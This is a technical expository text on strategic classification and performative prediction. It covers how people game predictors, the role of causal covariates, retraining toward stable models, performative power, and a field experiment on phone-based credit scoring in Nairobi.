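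A predictor can encourage improvement even if it uses no causes of the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example, which one can read as a school that scores students on homework alone. Homework marks depend on mastery, and mastery depends on hours of study. Suppose that raising study by p and the mark by q costs a student ½p² − ½pq + ⅝q². The middle term means that studying makes it easier to get a better mark. She then does best by raising her mark by 1 and her study by 0.5, so her mastery rises by 0.5. If the middle term has a plus sign, because polishing homework takes time away from study, she again raises her mark by 1 but cuts her study by 0.5, and her mastery falls. The predictor and the causal graph are the same in both versions, so knowing both is not enough to tell whether students will improve.

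### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

A software company may find that applicants who contribute to open-source projects tend to be better programmers. Rewarding contributions will produce better programmers if contributing builds skill, but only more contributions if skilled people are just more likely to contribute. Past data on contributions and skill often fit both explanations.

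Miller and colleagues prove that designing a predictor that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding causal directions, which past data alone generally cannot reveal. Suppose a method takes past data and the costs of changing each covariate, and either finds such a predictor or correctly determines that none exists. Someone who knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not in which direction, could run the method with costs that let applicants change only their contributions. Contributions cause skill if the method finds a predictor, and skill causes contributions if it doesn't. Repeating this test for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

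The proof assumes that whenever one variable directly causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This assumption fails if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has mean zero, because X then affects how widely Y varies but not its average.

Miller and colleagues stress that they have not found a new computational barrier. A leader who knows the directions from experiments or expertise can use them. In their work on social burden, Milli and colleagues assumed a cost function under which only moves that improve the expected outcome cost anything. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function from data also requires knowing what causes what.

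### Rules that draw effort into useful actions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, assume the leader already has this knowledge. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The leader sees only the covariates but knows how each action affects them. In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark.

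Suppose an hour of study adds 6 points to both the test and homework marks, an hour spent on cheating adds 10 points to the test alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 10 points to the homework alone. Students cheat if the teacher counts only the test and look up answers if she counts only the homework. If she weights them equally, an hour of study adds 6 points to the grade and an hour of either alternative adds 5, so students study. Students can game either covariate, but a grade that uses both rewards the action that raises both.

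Now suppose an hour of study adds only 4 points to each mark. A student can get the same marks from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of looking up answers, which leaves 12 minutes to raise them further. No grading rule that rewards higher marks will then make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum of the covariates can induce the desired effort whenever agents cannot get the same covariates with less effort by switching to other actions. More complicated rules cannot induce any effort that a weighted sum cannot, as long as higher covariates never lower the score.

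The result gives a leader who cares about behaviour a reason to keep manipulable covariates, because a predictor that nobody can influence rules out gaming but also removes the incentive to improve. However, the model has no outcome to predict, and the weights that make students study may not be the ones that best predict their mastery. Rewards can also discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's argument that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if a child-welfare agency's risk score counts their use of these services.

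### Three aims that can conflict

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) distinguishes three aims a leader may have: to predict outcomes accurately after agents respond, to improve the outcomes, and to estimate the causal effect of each covariate. The paper illustrates the conflict between these aims with an insurer that knows whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Only the licence and defensive driving affect safety, each with a coefficient of 1.

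Customers can take two actions. Buying a car makes them drive more defensively to protect it, which adds 2 to safety. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches them how motorcyclists behave, which adds 1, but it also makes them more reckless, which subtracts 2. The cost of an action is half the square of its amount. The figures below use these numbers and assume the insurer rewards one covariate with a weight of 1.

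| Covariate rewarded | Change in predicted safety | Change in actual safety | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Rewarding the licence uses the correct causal weights for the three visible covariates, but it makes driving more dangerous. Of the three, rewarding car ownership improves safety the most, although owning a car does not itself affect safety. Rewarding minivan ownership improves accuracy because many minivan drivers are careful parents.

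Shavit and colleagues assume that agents' changes are uncorrelated with their original covariates. They show that the MSE is then the sum of the error on the original population, the error from misjudging the effect of the response, and a constant. If everybody responds, the second term is the last column of the table.

The minivan example also shows what goes wrong when the leader omits a cause. If defensive driving is left out, a regression on past data attributes its effect to the minivan. If customers could switch to minivans for the discount, they would drive no more carefully than before, and the discount would be unjustified. Neither of the two actions in the example changes the type of car, so the correlation between minivans and defensive driving holds.

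Shavit and colleagues write that the true causal weights serve accuracy, estimation and improvement if the leader sees every cause. Their formula supports this for the first two aims, but not in general for improvement. Suppose two visible causes affect the outcome equally, and one unit of effort can change the first by 1 or the second by 2. Among rules whose squared weights add up to 1, the one that improves the outcome most gives the second cause four times the weight of the first, and improves the outcome 17% more than equal weights would. A leader who wants improvement would therefore give more weight to the causes that agents can change easily, even if this makes the predictions less accurate.

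### Two kinds of shift

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) consider only accuracy. They point out that any change in outcomes, even an improvement, can make a predictor less accurate. In their model, the outcome depends on visible and hidden causes, and the leader also sees covariates that only correlate with the hidden causes.

If the classifier uses only those correlated covariates, a response changes both how common each covariate value is and the chance of a positive outcome at that value. The new chance at a value x′ is the average of the old chances at all the values people moved to x′ from, weighted by how many came from each. When the college sets its threshold at 50 and coaching doesn't improve the outcome, almost everybody who scores exactly 50 after the response started below it, so a score that used to indicate a qualified applicant now usually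 indicates an unqualified one. More data from after the response can't separate these applicants from the few who had 50 all along, but a college that knows how people respond can work out the new relation from the old data.

If the classifier uses only visible causes, and these are independent of the hidden ones, the response changes how common each value is but not what it indicates. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Without that independence, the response can change both, as it does for the school that uses hours of study but leaves out earlier schooling. A classifier that uses both types of covariate must handle both kinds of shift, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld propose a learning method that balances them.

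### When causal covariates leave no errors

The bank that requires an income of 60 makes no errors because every borrower who reaches that income repays. Góis and colleagues base the general result on what they call the ambiguous region, the values of the causal covariates at which either outcome is possible, depending on something hidden. For the bank, this region runs from an income of 40 to just below 60. The max-gap, which is the greatest distance from a point in the region to the region's upper edge, is therefore 20.

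Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The causal covariates and the hidden variable fully determine the outcome.
- Changing the causal covariates in the favourable direction never makes the outcome worse.
- The upper edge is within a finite distance of every ambiguous point.
- The cost of a move is its length.

A classifier that accepts only people at or beyond the upper edge then makes no errors, as long as the budget is at least the max-gap. The reasoning is the same as for the bank.

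Góis and colleagues give an example with a hidden trait U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The causal covariate X_c is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the outcome is positive if X_c + 0.5U is at least 0. A second covariate, X_s, is spread evenly from −1 to 1 if U = 0 and from 0 to 2 if U = 1. X_s therefore carries information about U, but it doesn't affect the outcome. The ambiguous region of X_c runs from −0.5 to 0, and the max-gap is 0.5.

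The error rates follow from their geometry. At a budget of 0.2, the causal classifier, which accepts everyone with X_c of at least 0, gets 7.5% of decisions wrong, while the best linear classifier that also uses X_s gets 6.3% wrong. At a budget of 1/3, both get 4.2% wrong. Above that, no linear classifier does better than the causal one, though some that give X_s a small weight do equally well. At 0.5 the errors disappear. The causal classifier can therefore be the best choice at budgets well below the max-gap.

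X_s and X_c take equal effort to change, and the best classifiers that use X_s give it less weight than X_c, so applicants change only X_c and there is no gaming in this comparison. Using X_s causes errors because it lowers the requirement for people with a high X_s. Those with U = 0 may then stop changing X_c before their outcome becomes positive.

### How much depends on the assumptions

If the ambiguous region is unbounded, no threshold guarantees a positive outcome. Suppose the hidden amount that helps a borrower repay is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, instead of lying between −10 and 10. Then 2.3% of the borrowers who just reach an income of 60 will default. A threshold of 65 reduces this to 0.1%, but borrowers have to raise their incomes further to reach it.

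Everyone in the ambiguous region must also have a large enough budget. If half of the applicants in the example with U can't change X_c at all, the causal classifier wrongly rejects about 6% of all applicants, however large the others' budgets are.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier uses the cause itself. A bank usually sees a document that states a borrower's income. If the borrower can falsify the document, she can reach the threshold without becoming more likely to repay, and the bank's guarantee fails even though income causes repayment.

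When chance also affects the outcome, Góis and colleagues split the log loss after the response into three parts. The first arises because the classifier lacks information about the hidden variable. The second, transfer error, comes from using a relation that held before the response but no longer does. The third is randomness that would remain even if the leader knew the hidden variable.

A classifier with the correct probabilities given the causal covariates has no transfer error, but it ignores what the other covariates reveal about the hidden variable. A classifier that uses all covariates misses less information, but its transfer error has no upper limit. For example, if it assigns a 99% chance of repayment to borrowers who have gamed it, each default among them has a log loss of 4.6, and that loss grows without limit as the assigned chance approaches 100%. Under squared error, the loss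 from a single prediction of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1.

Góis and colleagues bound the loss of the causal classifier by the sum of two entropies, which measure uncertainty about the hidden variable and about the outcome given the covariates. This bound can be as high as 1.39 when the hidden variable is a coin toss. Because the classifier still gives correct probabilities, its loss is at most 0.69, but a leader who predicts 50% for everybody also has a log loss of 0.69. The guarantee therefore rules out very large losses but does not ensure useful predictions. It also requires the hidden variable to be independent of the causal covariates, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld assume.

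### Can agents gain from a stricter classifier?

A leader who anticipates the response sets a stricter standard. Góis and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that agents are then worse off on average if they care only about acceptance and the cost of reaching it. But a false acceptance can harm the person accepted, as when a borrower defaults and loses her home. Góis and colleagues therefore subtract a loss, δ₂, from the utility of anyone the classifier accepts whose outcome is negative.

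The example with U, at a budget of 0.5, shows how this changes the result. Acceptance is worth 0.5 to each agent.

| | Classifier that ignores the response | Causal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 87.25% | 75% |
| Share accepted with a negative outcome | 16.16% | 0% |
| Average cost of moving | about 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| Average utility | about 0.381 − 0.162δ₂ | 0.3125 |

Agents are better off on average with the stricter causal classifier once δ₂ exceeds about 0.43, mainly because many people who would otherwise be accepted with a negative outcome now improve enough to get a positive one. Since acceptance is worth 0.5, agents can benefit on average even when a false acceptance still brings a small net gain. But the causal classifier also rejects some people the other would have accepted, who make up 12.25% of the population. Those among them with a positive outcome are worse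 off, because they lose the benefit of acceptance without avoiding any harm.

### What the simulations test

Góis and colleagues also searched a grid of linear classifiers on three simulated data sets of 20,000 cases each. As the budget grew, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious covariate, and eventually none. They then chose classifiers for one budget and tested them with a larger one. Causal classifiers chosen for a budget of at least the max-gap still made no errors, while classifiers that used the spurious covariate became less accurate.

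In another simulation, with log loss and classifiers trained before agents responded, they varied how easy each covariate was to change. The causal classifier was much better when the spurious covariate was easy to change. It was slightly worse when the causal covariate was easy to change, because agents then had little reason to game the classifier and the spurious covariate remained informative.

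Góis and colleagues also ran tests using income and age from a real credit data set, with income as the causal covariate and age as the spurious one. The results had the same pattern, but the researchers generated the hidden variable, the outcomes and the responses, so the tests check the theory on realistic distributions of covariates but not on the behaviour of real borrowers. Age is also an odd choice for a covariate that applicants manipulate, since they can lie about it but can't change it.

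### Learning causes from the responses

Causal directions are hard to find in past data, but a leader who can publish different predictors can run experiments instead, because each predictor changes what agents do. Shavit and colleagues use this to find the linear rule that improves outcomes most. The leader gives one group of agents a rule that rewards nothing, and gives each other group a rule that rewards a single covariate. The differences in average outcome between the first group and the others, rescaled, are the weights of the best rule.

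In the insurance example, the differences are 2 for owning a car, 0 for the minivan and −1 for the licence, so the insurer should reward car ownership and penalise the licence half as much. It doesn't need to know which actions customers took or that defensive driving matters. But its predictions are less accurate during the tests, and it has to wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend the method where outcomes follow soon after decisions.

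*Strategic instrumental variable regression* (Harris, 2021) uses the published weights as an instrument to estimate causal effects when some causes are hidden. An instrument changes the covariates, is independent of the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the covariates. With a single covariate, the method, two-stage least squares, divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the covariate. If raising the weight on school grades by one unit raises applicants' school grades by 0.4 and their later college grades by 0.2, the estimated effect of school grades on college grades is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Hidden causes such as family background don't distort this estimate if the college draws the weight at random for each applicant.

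The accompanying paper, *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021), proves that for one covariate, the estimation error is the chance association between the weights and applicants' baseline outcomes, divided by the association between the weights and the covariate. Randomisation makes the first association shrink as the number of applicants grows. The second is larger if applicants respond more strongly, so strategic behaviour makes the estimate more precise, and the college could not form an estimate if nobody responded.

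Harris tested the method on artificial data modelled on the records of 1,000 college students. In these data, each extra point in school grades raised college grades by 0.5, and scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, had no effect. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05, and more data did not remove the mistake. The error of the instrumental-variable estimate kept falling over 5,000 rounds, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

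The college can randomise around weights it considers reasonable, which limits how differently it treats applicants. But by the error bound Harris reports, if the college halves the variance of the weights, it needs four times as many applicants for the same precision. The method also assumes that effects are linear and that applicants know the rule and respond rationally to it.

The condition that the weights affect the outcome only through the covariates can also fail. In the insurance example, a reward for owning a car raises ownership by 1 and safety by 2, so the method would estimate the effect of ownership on safety as 2. The true effect is 0, because the added safety comes from defensive driving, which the insurer doesn't see. But the estimate correctly predicts how much safer customers become for each unit by which the reward raises ownership, which the insurer needs to know when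 deciding whether to offer the reward.

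## What happens when the predictor is retrained on the responses it caused?

Leaders can learn from responses by deliberately varying the published rule, but more often they just retrain. Every month or year they fit a new predictor to the latest data, which people produced while responding to the old one. The new predictor then changes the data again.

In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the distribution map links each model, with parameters θ, to the distribution D(θ) that its deployment brings about. The map has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the population reacts to each model as if it were the first. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. Retraining then chooses

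θ_{k+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_k))

A model θ is performatively stable if retraining on the data it caused, D(θ), returns the same model. Its performative risk is its loss on that data, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the deployment error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The leader in the one-shot game looks for the optimal model, while retraining can only settle on a stable one.

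### A stable model that is not the best one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. One can read it as a school that predicts which pupils will pass an exam. X is 1 for pupils with good earlier marks and −1 for pupils with poor ones. The school predicts f(X) = 1/2 + θX, and teachers give more attention to pupils with high predictions, so a pupil passes with probability

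1/2 + μX + ε(f(X) − 1/2)

Here μ is the baseline effect of earlier marks and ε is the strength of the feedback. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, raising a prediction by one percentage point raises the pupil's chance of passing by 0.25 percentage points.

Since f(X) − 1/2 is θX, the chance of passing is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If the school starts by predicting 50% for everybody, θ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133. The performative risk under squared loss is

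PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2. The table splits it into the variance of the outcome and the squared gap between prediction and pass rate.

| θ | Prediction for pupils with good marks | Their pass rate | Variance | Squared gap | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
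| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model is wrong by 5 points for every pupil. It still has the lowest error because exaggerated predictions widen the real difference between the two kinds of pupils, which makes their results easier to predict. Pupils with poor marks do worse as a result. Their pass rate is 40% when the school predicts the same for everybody, 36.7% under the stable model and 35% under the optimal one. If both kinds of pupils are equally common, the average prediction is 50% in every row, so a leader who watched only the average would miss this decline.

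Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the present data well, and steering, which means moving the population to data that are easier to predict. On the data that result from deploying the stable model, the model with θ = 0.2 has an MSE of 0.2367, which is 0.0044 higher than the stable model's. Deploying the θ = 0.2 model changes the data, which lowers its MSE by 0.0067, so steering more than makes up for the poorer fit.

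With ε = 0.25, the net gain is less than 1% of the error, but it is much larger when feedback is stronger. At ε = 0.6, retraining settles at θ = 0.25 with an MSE of 0.1875. The school could reduce the MSE to 0.1 by predicting that all pupils with good marks will pass and all others will fail. The pass rates would then be 90% and 10%, compared with 60% and 40% if both groups received the same prediction.

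In Frankel and Kartik's model, the fixed point of 0.68 is also stable and the optimal weight is 0.59, but here the leader gains by responding less to the covariate. In both cases the leader has to resist retraining. At θ = 0.2, a regression on the resulting data gives 0.15, and a school that kept retraining would drift back to 0.133.

### Why stable models are easy to check and hard to doubt

The leader can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, fitting a new model and comparing the two. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how well every other model would perform after its own deployment, which the present data generally don't show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the leader sees never contradict the model.

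In a medical example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a prediction that a patient will probably die can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the hospital's records support the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then asks whether such predictors are worth having. The school example gives a reason to doubt that they are, because the stable model predicts both pass rates exactly but is not the most accurate model the school could deploy.

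### When retraining settles

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants, which here have the letters usual in this literature:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models differ by a distance d in their parameters, the Wasserstein distance between the data they bring about is at most εd.
- The smoothness constant β limits how much the data affect the direction of training. When a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β.
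- The convexity constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Moving the parameters one unit away from the minimum changes the gradient by at least γ.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ_PS, and repeated retraining converges to it:

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

The proof compares the results of the leader retraining from two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the average gradients at any given parameters differ by at most βεd. Since the gradient changes by at least γ per unit change in the parameters, the two new models are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer. Retraining doesn't change the stable model, so taking it as one of the two gives the bound.

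For the school, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε. With ε = 0.25, each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model.

The condition can fail even when a stable model exists. Suppose a navigation service forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and drivers avoid the road so strongly that the actual delay is 30 − 1.5θ. A forecast of 12 minutes would come true. The theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon guarantees that such a forecast exists, but not that retraining will reach it. If the service starts with 10 and then always forecasts the last actual delay, its first five forecasts are 10, 15, 7.5, 18.75 and 1.9, and each error is one and a half times the previous one. Since delays can't be negative, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 30.

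### When no single model is stable

As Podimata notes, performative prediction assumes that the response is smooth instead of modelling what agents want. Agents who respond exactly can violate that assumption. The insurer in the earlier example predicts 0.10 + δ for red cars and 0.10 − δ for grey ones, and repainting costs an owner as much as a 0.04 rise in the estimate. An arbitrarily small increase in δ above 0.02 makes every owner of a red car repaint it, so the sensitivity is infinite.

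Suppose the insurer has new customers every year and retrains on the previous year's claims. It starts with δ = 0.05, which fits the old data, and everybody ends up with a grey car. These cars have a claim rate of 10%, so the insurer sets δ to 0. The next year nobody repaints, red cars again have more claims, and the insurer returns to 0.05. The cycle never ends because no value of δ is stable. Its MSE alternates between 0.0925 and 0.0900, while a δ fixed just below 0.02 would give 0.0884.

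Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest helps somewhat. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning algorithm with sublinear external regret converges to performative stability. External regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. It is sublinear if the difference per round shrinks to zero. A sequence of models is stable if, in the long run, no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the deployed models produced.

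For example, an insurer might fit δ each year to the pooled claims of all past years. Its δ then approaches 0.02, moving slightly above and below it, and drivers repaint in about 60% of years. The average MSE is about 0.0896. In hindsight, no other δ would have fitted those claims better, but the insurer would have had a lower error if it had kept δ just below 0.02 from the start, so that drivers never repainted.

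### How far the leader can move the population

How much a leader can gain by steering depends on how strongly people react to its choice of model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is a person's present data, z_f(u) is her data if the firm deploys model f, and dist is a distance that the investigator chooses. Manipulability measures how far agents can move the predictions, and performative power measures how far the leader can move the agents. The definition doesn't require knowledge of the market or of the firm's goals. An investigator who measures the effect of any one change, such as swapping the top two items in a list of recommendations, has a lower bound on P.

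A leader with little power can gain little by steering instead of training on past data in the ordinary way. Let L be the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Every model leaves the data within P of the present data, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart, and a given model's loss differs between them by at most 2LP. The model that the leader fits to past data has the lowest loss on those data. Going from the past data to the data each model causes can raise the fitted model's loss by at most 2LP and lower the optimal model's loss by at most 2LP. The fitted model's performative risk is therefore at most 4LP above the lowest possible.

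In the college example, applicants will buy coaching to raise their scores by up to 20 points. If the college applies one threshold to everybody, only applicants up to 20 points below it change their scores, and the average change over all applicants is 2 points. If the college could set a personal threshold for each applicant, just within her reach, the average change would be 18 points. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that such personalisation maximises a firm's power.

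A college has less power over applicants who have alternatives, and they game its classifier less. If admission is worth 1 to an applicant but another college gives her 0.6 for certain, she will spend at most 0.4 on coaching, which buys 8 points instead of 20. When two firms offer interchangeable services and applicants always choose the better offer, *Performative Power* finds that neither firm has any power at a symmetric equilibrium. Both use the lowest threshold at which they don't make a loss. A firm that raised its threshold would lose its applicants to the other without changing what they do. This result depends on applicants switching for the slightest advantage, which few real markets allow.

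When many competing firms with the same loss share the population equally, their symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point. If they colluded, they would have the power of a monopoly and choose the performatively optimal model.

### Do causal covariates end the need to retrain?

A leader might avoid the loop by using covariates whose relation to the outcome doesn't change. *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) uses a causal model of performativity to show that a predictor based on a Markov blanket of the outcome closes the feedback loop and might need no further adaptation. Another abstract of the same work states the result for covariates that directly affect the outcome.

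The two conditions differ in the student example. The Markov blanket includes the homework mark, and a predictor that uses the mark needs retraining if students start to copy. The direct causes (study and earlier schooling) form an invariant set, so retraining a predictor based on them returns the same function, apart from sampling error.

This stability holds only if the leader retrains on the covariates it already allows. If the school uses the stable blanket, students have no reason to spoil their homework, so homework marks in the new data are highly informative. A school that retrained with all five covariates would put homework back into the predictor and give students a reason to spoil it again.

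Stability also does not make a causal predictor the best choice. In the earlier warning-device example, the stable blanket was a stable choice, but a predictor that used only the direct cause had a lower deployment error because it led drivers to install the device.

Using causal covariates does not stop a model from changing when it is retrained if the prediction itself affects the outcome. Earlier marks directly affect whether a pupil passes, yet retraining still moves θ from 0.1 to 0.125. The pupil's result also depends on the prediction, so the relation between marks and results changes with every model.

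### Separating the effect of a prediction from its accuracy

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this case, in which predictions change outcomes but not covariates. Suppose each unit of prediction adds α units to the outcome, and the noise doesn't depend on the prediction. If the leader trains a new model on data collected under an old one and then deploys it, its MSE rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. For instance, if each predicted exam point adds a quarter of a point to a pupil's result and the two models' predictions differ by 8 points, the MSE rises by (0.25 × 8)² = 4. This error remains however much data on covariates and outcomes the leader collects under the old model.

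The remedy they examine is to record each prediction and treat it as a further input. The leader then estimates

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with covariates x if the leader gave them the prediction ŷ. This function stays the same when the model changes, so it can forecast how a new model would perform before anybody deploys it.

Recording predictions is not enough to separate the baseline effect from feedback when the model is deterministic, because everyone with the same covariates gets the same prediction. At the model's stable point, the school sees pass rates of 63.3% and 36.7%, which fit a baseline effect of 0.1 with feedback of 0.25 and a baseline effect of 0.133 with no feedback equally well. Moving to θ = 0.2 lowers the MSE to 0.2300 in the first case and raises it to 0.2367 in the second.

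Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which recorded data reveal the effect. One is when the predictions vary randomly. If the school added 5 percentage points to a random half of its predictions and subtracted 5 from the rest, the pass rates of the two groups would differ by 2.5 points. With about 3,000 pupils in each group, this difference would reach two standard errors.

Discrete predictions also help separate the effect of the predictions from that of the covariates. If a school labels pupils "at risk" below a certain mark, and the mark itself affects results only gradually, a jump in results at the cut-off must come from the label. Finally, it helps if the model is more complicated than the direct relation between covariates and outcome. If results would otherwise follow a straight line, bends in them that match bends in the predictions are due to the predictions.

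Hospitals face the same problem when they predict which patients will return soon after discharge. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high-risk prediction leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. A model retrained on these outcomes alone would learn that such patients are low-risk. If the hospital then withdrew the follow-up care, they would start coming back.

### Shifts that the model only partly causes

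In practice, data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the seasons or new laws. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model doesn't affect, and α_t is now its share. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ. The condition for tracking it therefore relaxes to

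ε < γ / ((1 − α_min)β)

where α_min is the smallest outside share. An outside component can thus make retraining work where it would otherwise fail. Suppose that 40% of the trips in the navigation service's data are on stretches where nobody follows the forecast and the delay averages 15 minutes. The factor falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the forecasts converge, slowly, to 12.6 minutes.

However, the stable model moves whenever the outside component does. Lee and Zrnic add up how much more loss retraining incurs than the stable model of each round. Their bound on this sum is proportional to the initial distance plus the total movement of the stable model, divided by 1 minus the largest possible factor. If that factor is 0.9, the movement is multiplied by ten.

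This magnification can occur in the navigation service. If the outside delay alternates between 15 and 16 minutes each round, the stable forecast moves only between 12.6 and 12.8. Forecasts based on the last round swing between 14.7 and 10.7, because the service corrects for the previous round's conditions and drivers overreact to the correction.

Lee and Zrnic also cover leaders who want the optimal model. Such a leader deploys slightly altered models to estimate how the performative risk changes with the parameters. The guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, but strong feedback can make it non-convex even if the loss is convex. For the school, this happens once ε exceeds one half.

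### What a leader who deploys once has to know instead

Retraining requires several deployments, outcomes that arrive between them, and a population that keeps responding in the same way. The leader must also be able to tolerate the errors of the early rounds. The school comes within 2% of its stable model after three rounds, but each round takes a full exam year. A leader that deploys only once must choose its model without data from D(θ) for any θ, so it has to rely on knowledge of how the population responds. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a leader that knows the map from θ to D(θ) well enough to simulate it can first run the rounds of retraining on a computer.

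Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask when data from before deployment are enough for learning. They prove that learning from such data is impossible if the response can be arbitrary. But suppose the chance of a positive outcome changes from p to a₁p + a₂ for people whom the classifier labels positive and to a₃p + a₄ for the others, and the leader knows all four constants. The leader can then use the old data to estimate, without bias, any classifier's error after the response, and any family of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary setting remains learnable.

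Their placebo example shows that minimising that error can mean making a bad outcome more likely. A classifier predicts whether a disease will progress, and the stress of a bad prognosis raises the chance of progression from p to (1 − a)p + a. A good prognosis has no effect. The classifier is wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − p) if it predicts progression and p if it doesn't, so it makes the fewest errors by predicting progression whenever p exceeds (1 − a)/(2 − a). With a = 0.2, this threshold is 44% instead of 50%. A patient whose chance of progression is 45% therefore gets a bad prognosis, which raises her chance to 56% but lowers the classifier's chance of error by only one percentage point, from 45% to 44%.

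## What happens when real people and firms respond?

The leader in the placebo example knows exactly how a prognosis affects patients. Lenders, insurers and governments seldom know this much about the people they score, so somebody has to measure the response. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured it by paying 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They used the measurements to design a predictor and tested it in the same study.

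### What it costs to change a phone habit

The experiment imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, where 27% of adults had a loan of this kind at the time. These apps record how applicants use their phones to predict whether they will repay. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app instead paid people according to their predicted income, intelligence or overall phone activity. The researchers were the leader, the participants were the agents, and the covariates were measures such as the number of calls and texts in a week.

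The app first recorded behaviour in weeks without rewards. In other weeks it offered each participant money for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for every text she sent in the evening. The behaviour and the rate were drawn at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the reward. To imitate borrowers who have had time to learn, they also held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with every participant.

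Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing behaviour j by an amount d costs a person α_j d²/(2γ). Here α_j measures how hard the behaviour is to change, and γ is her gaming ability. If each extra unit of the behaviour raises her payment by w_j, her best response has the same form as in Frankel and Kartik's model:

d = γ w_j / α_j

When money is measured in US cents, α is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action therefore leads a person with γ = 1 to send 29 more texts a week but make only 1.7 more calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

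*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the cost, α, of changing each of 64 behaviours. Receiving a call is about twice as hard to change as making one, since it takes somebody else's cooperation. The highest cost, in the billions, is for the share of time a person spends near the research centre's office. A value this large means only that participants hardly responded to the rewards on offer.

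### A rule that allows for the response

The standard rule in the experiment was a LASSO regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and so sets many weights to zero. It used behaviour from weeks without rewards. The robust rule minimises

(1/N) Σ_i [y_i − w_0 − Σ_j w_j (x_ij + γ_i w_j/α_j)]² + penalty

where y_i is the payment that person i should get, given her true income, and x_ij is her natural behaviour. The term γ_i w_j/α_j is the response that the weight itself provokes. The constant w_0 again absorbs the average response, so only differences in gaming ability reduce accuracy.

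Both rules could use at most three covariates. For income, they gave these weights:

| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (α) | Standard weight (cents) | Robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
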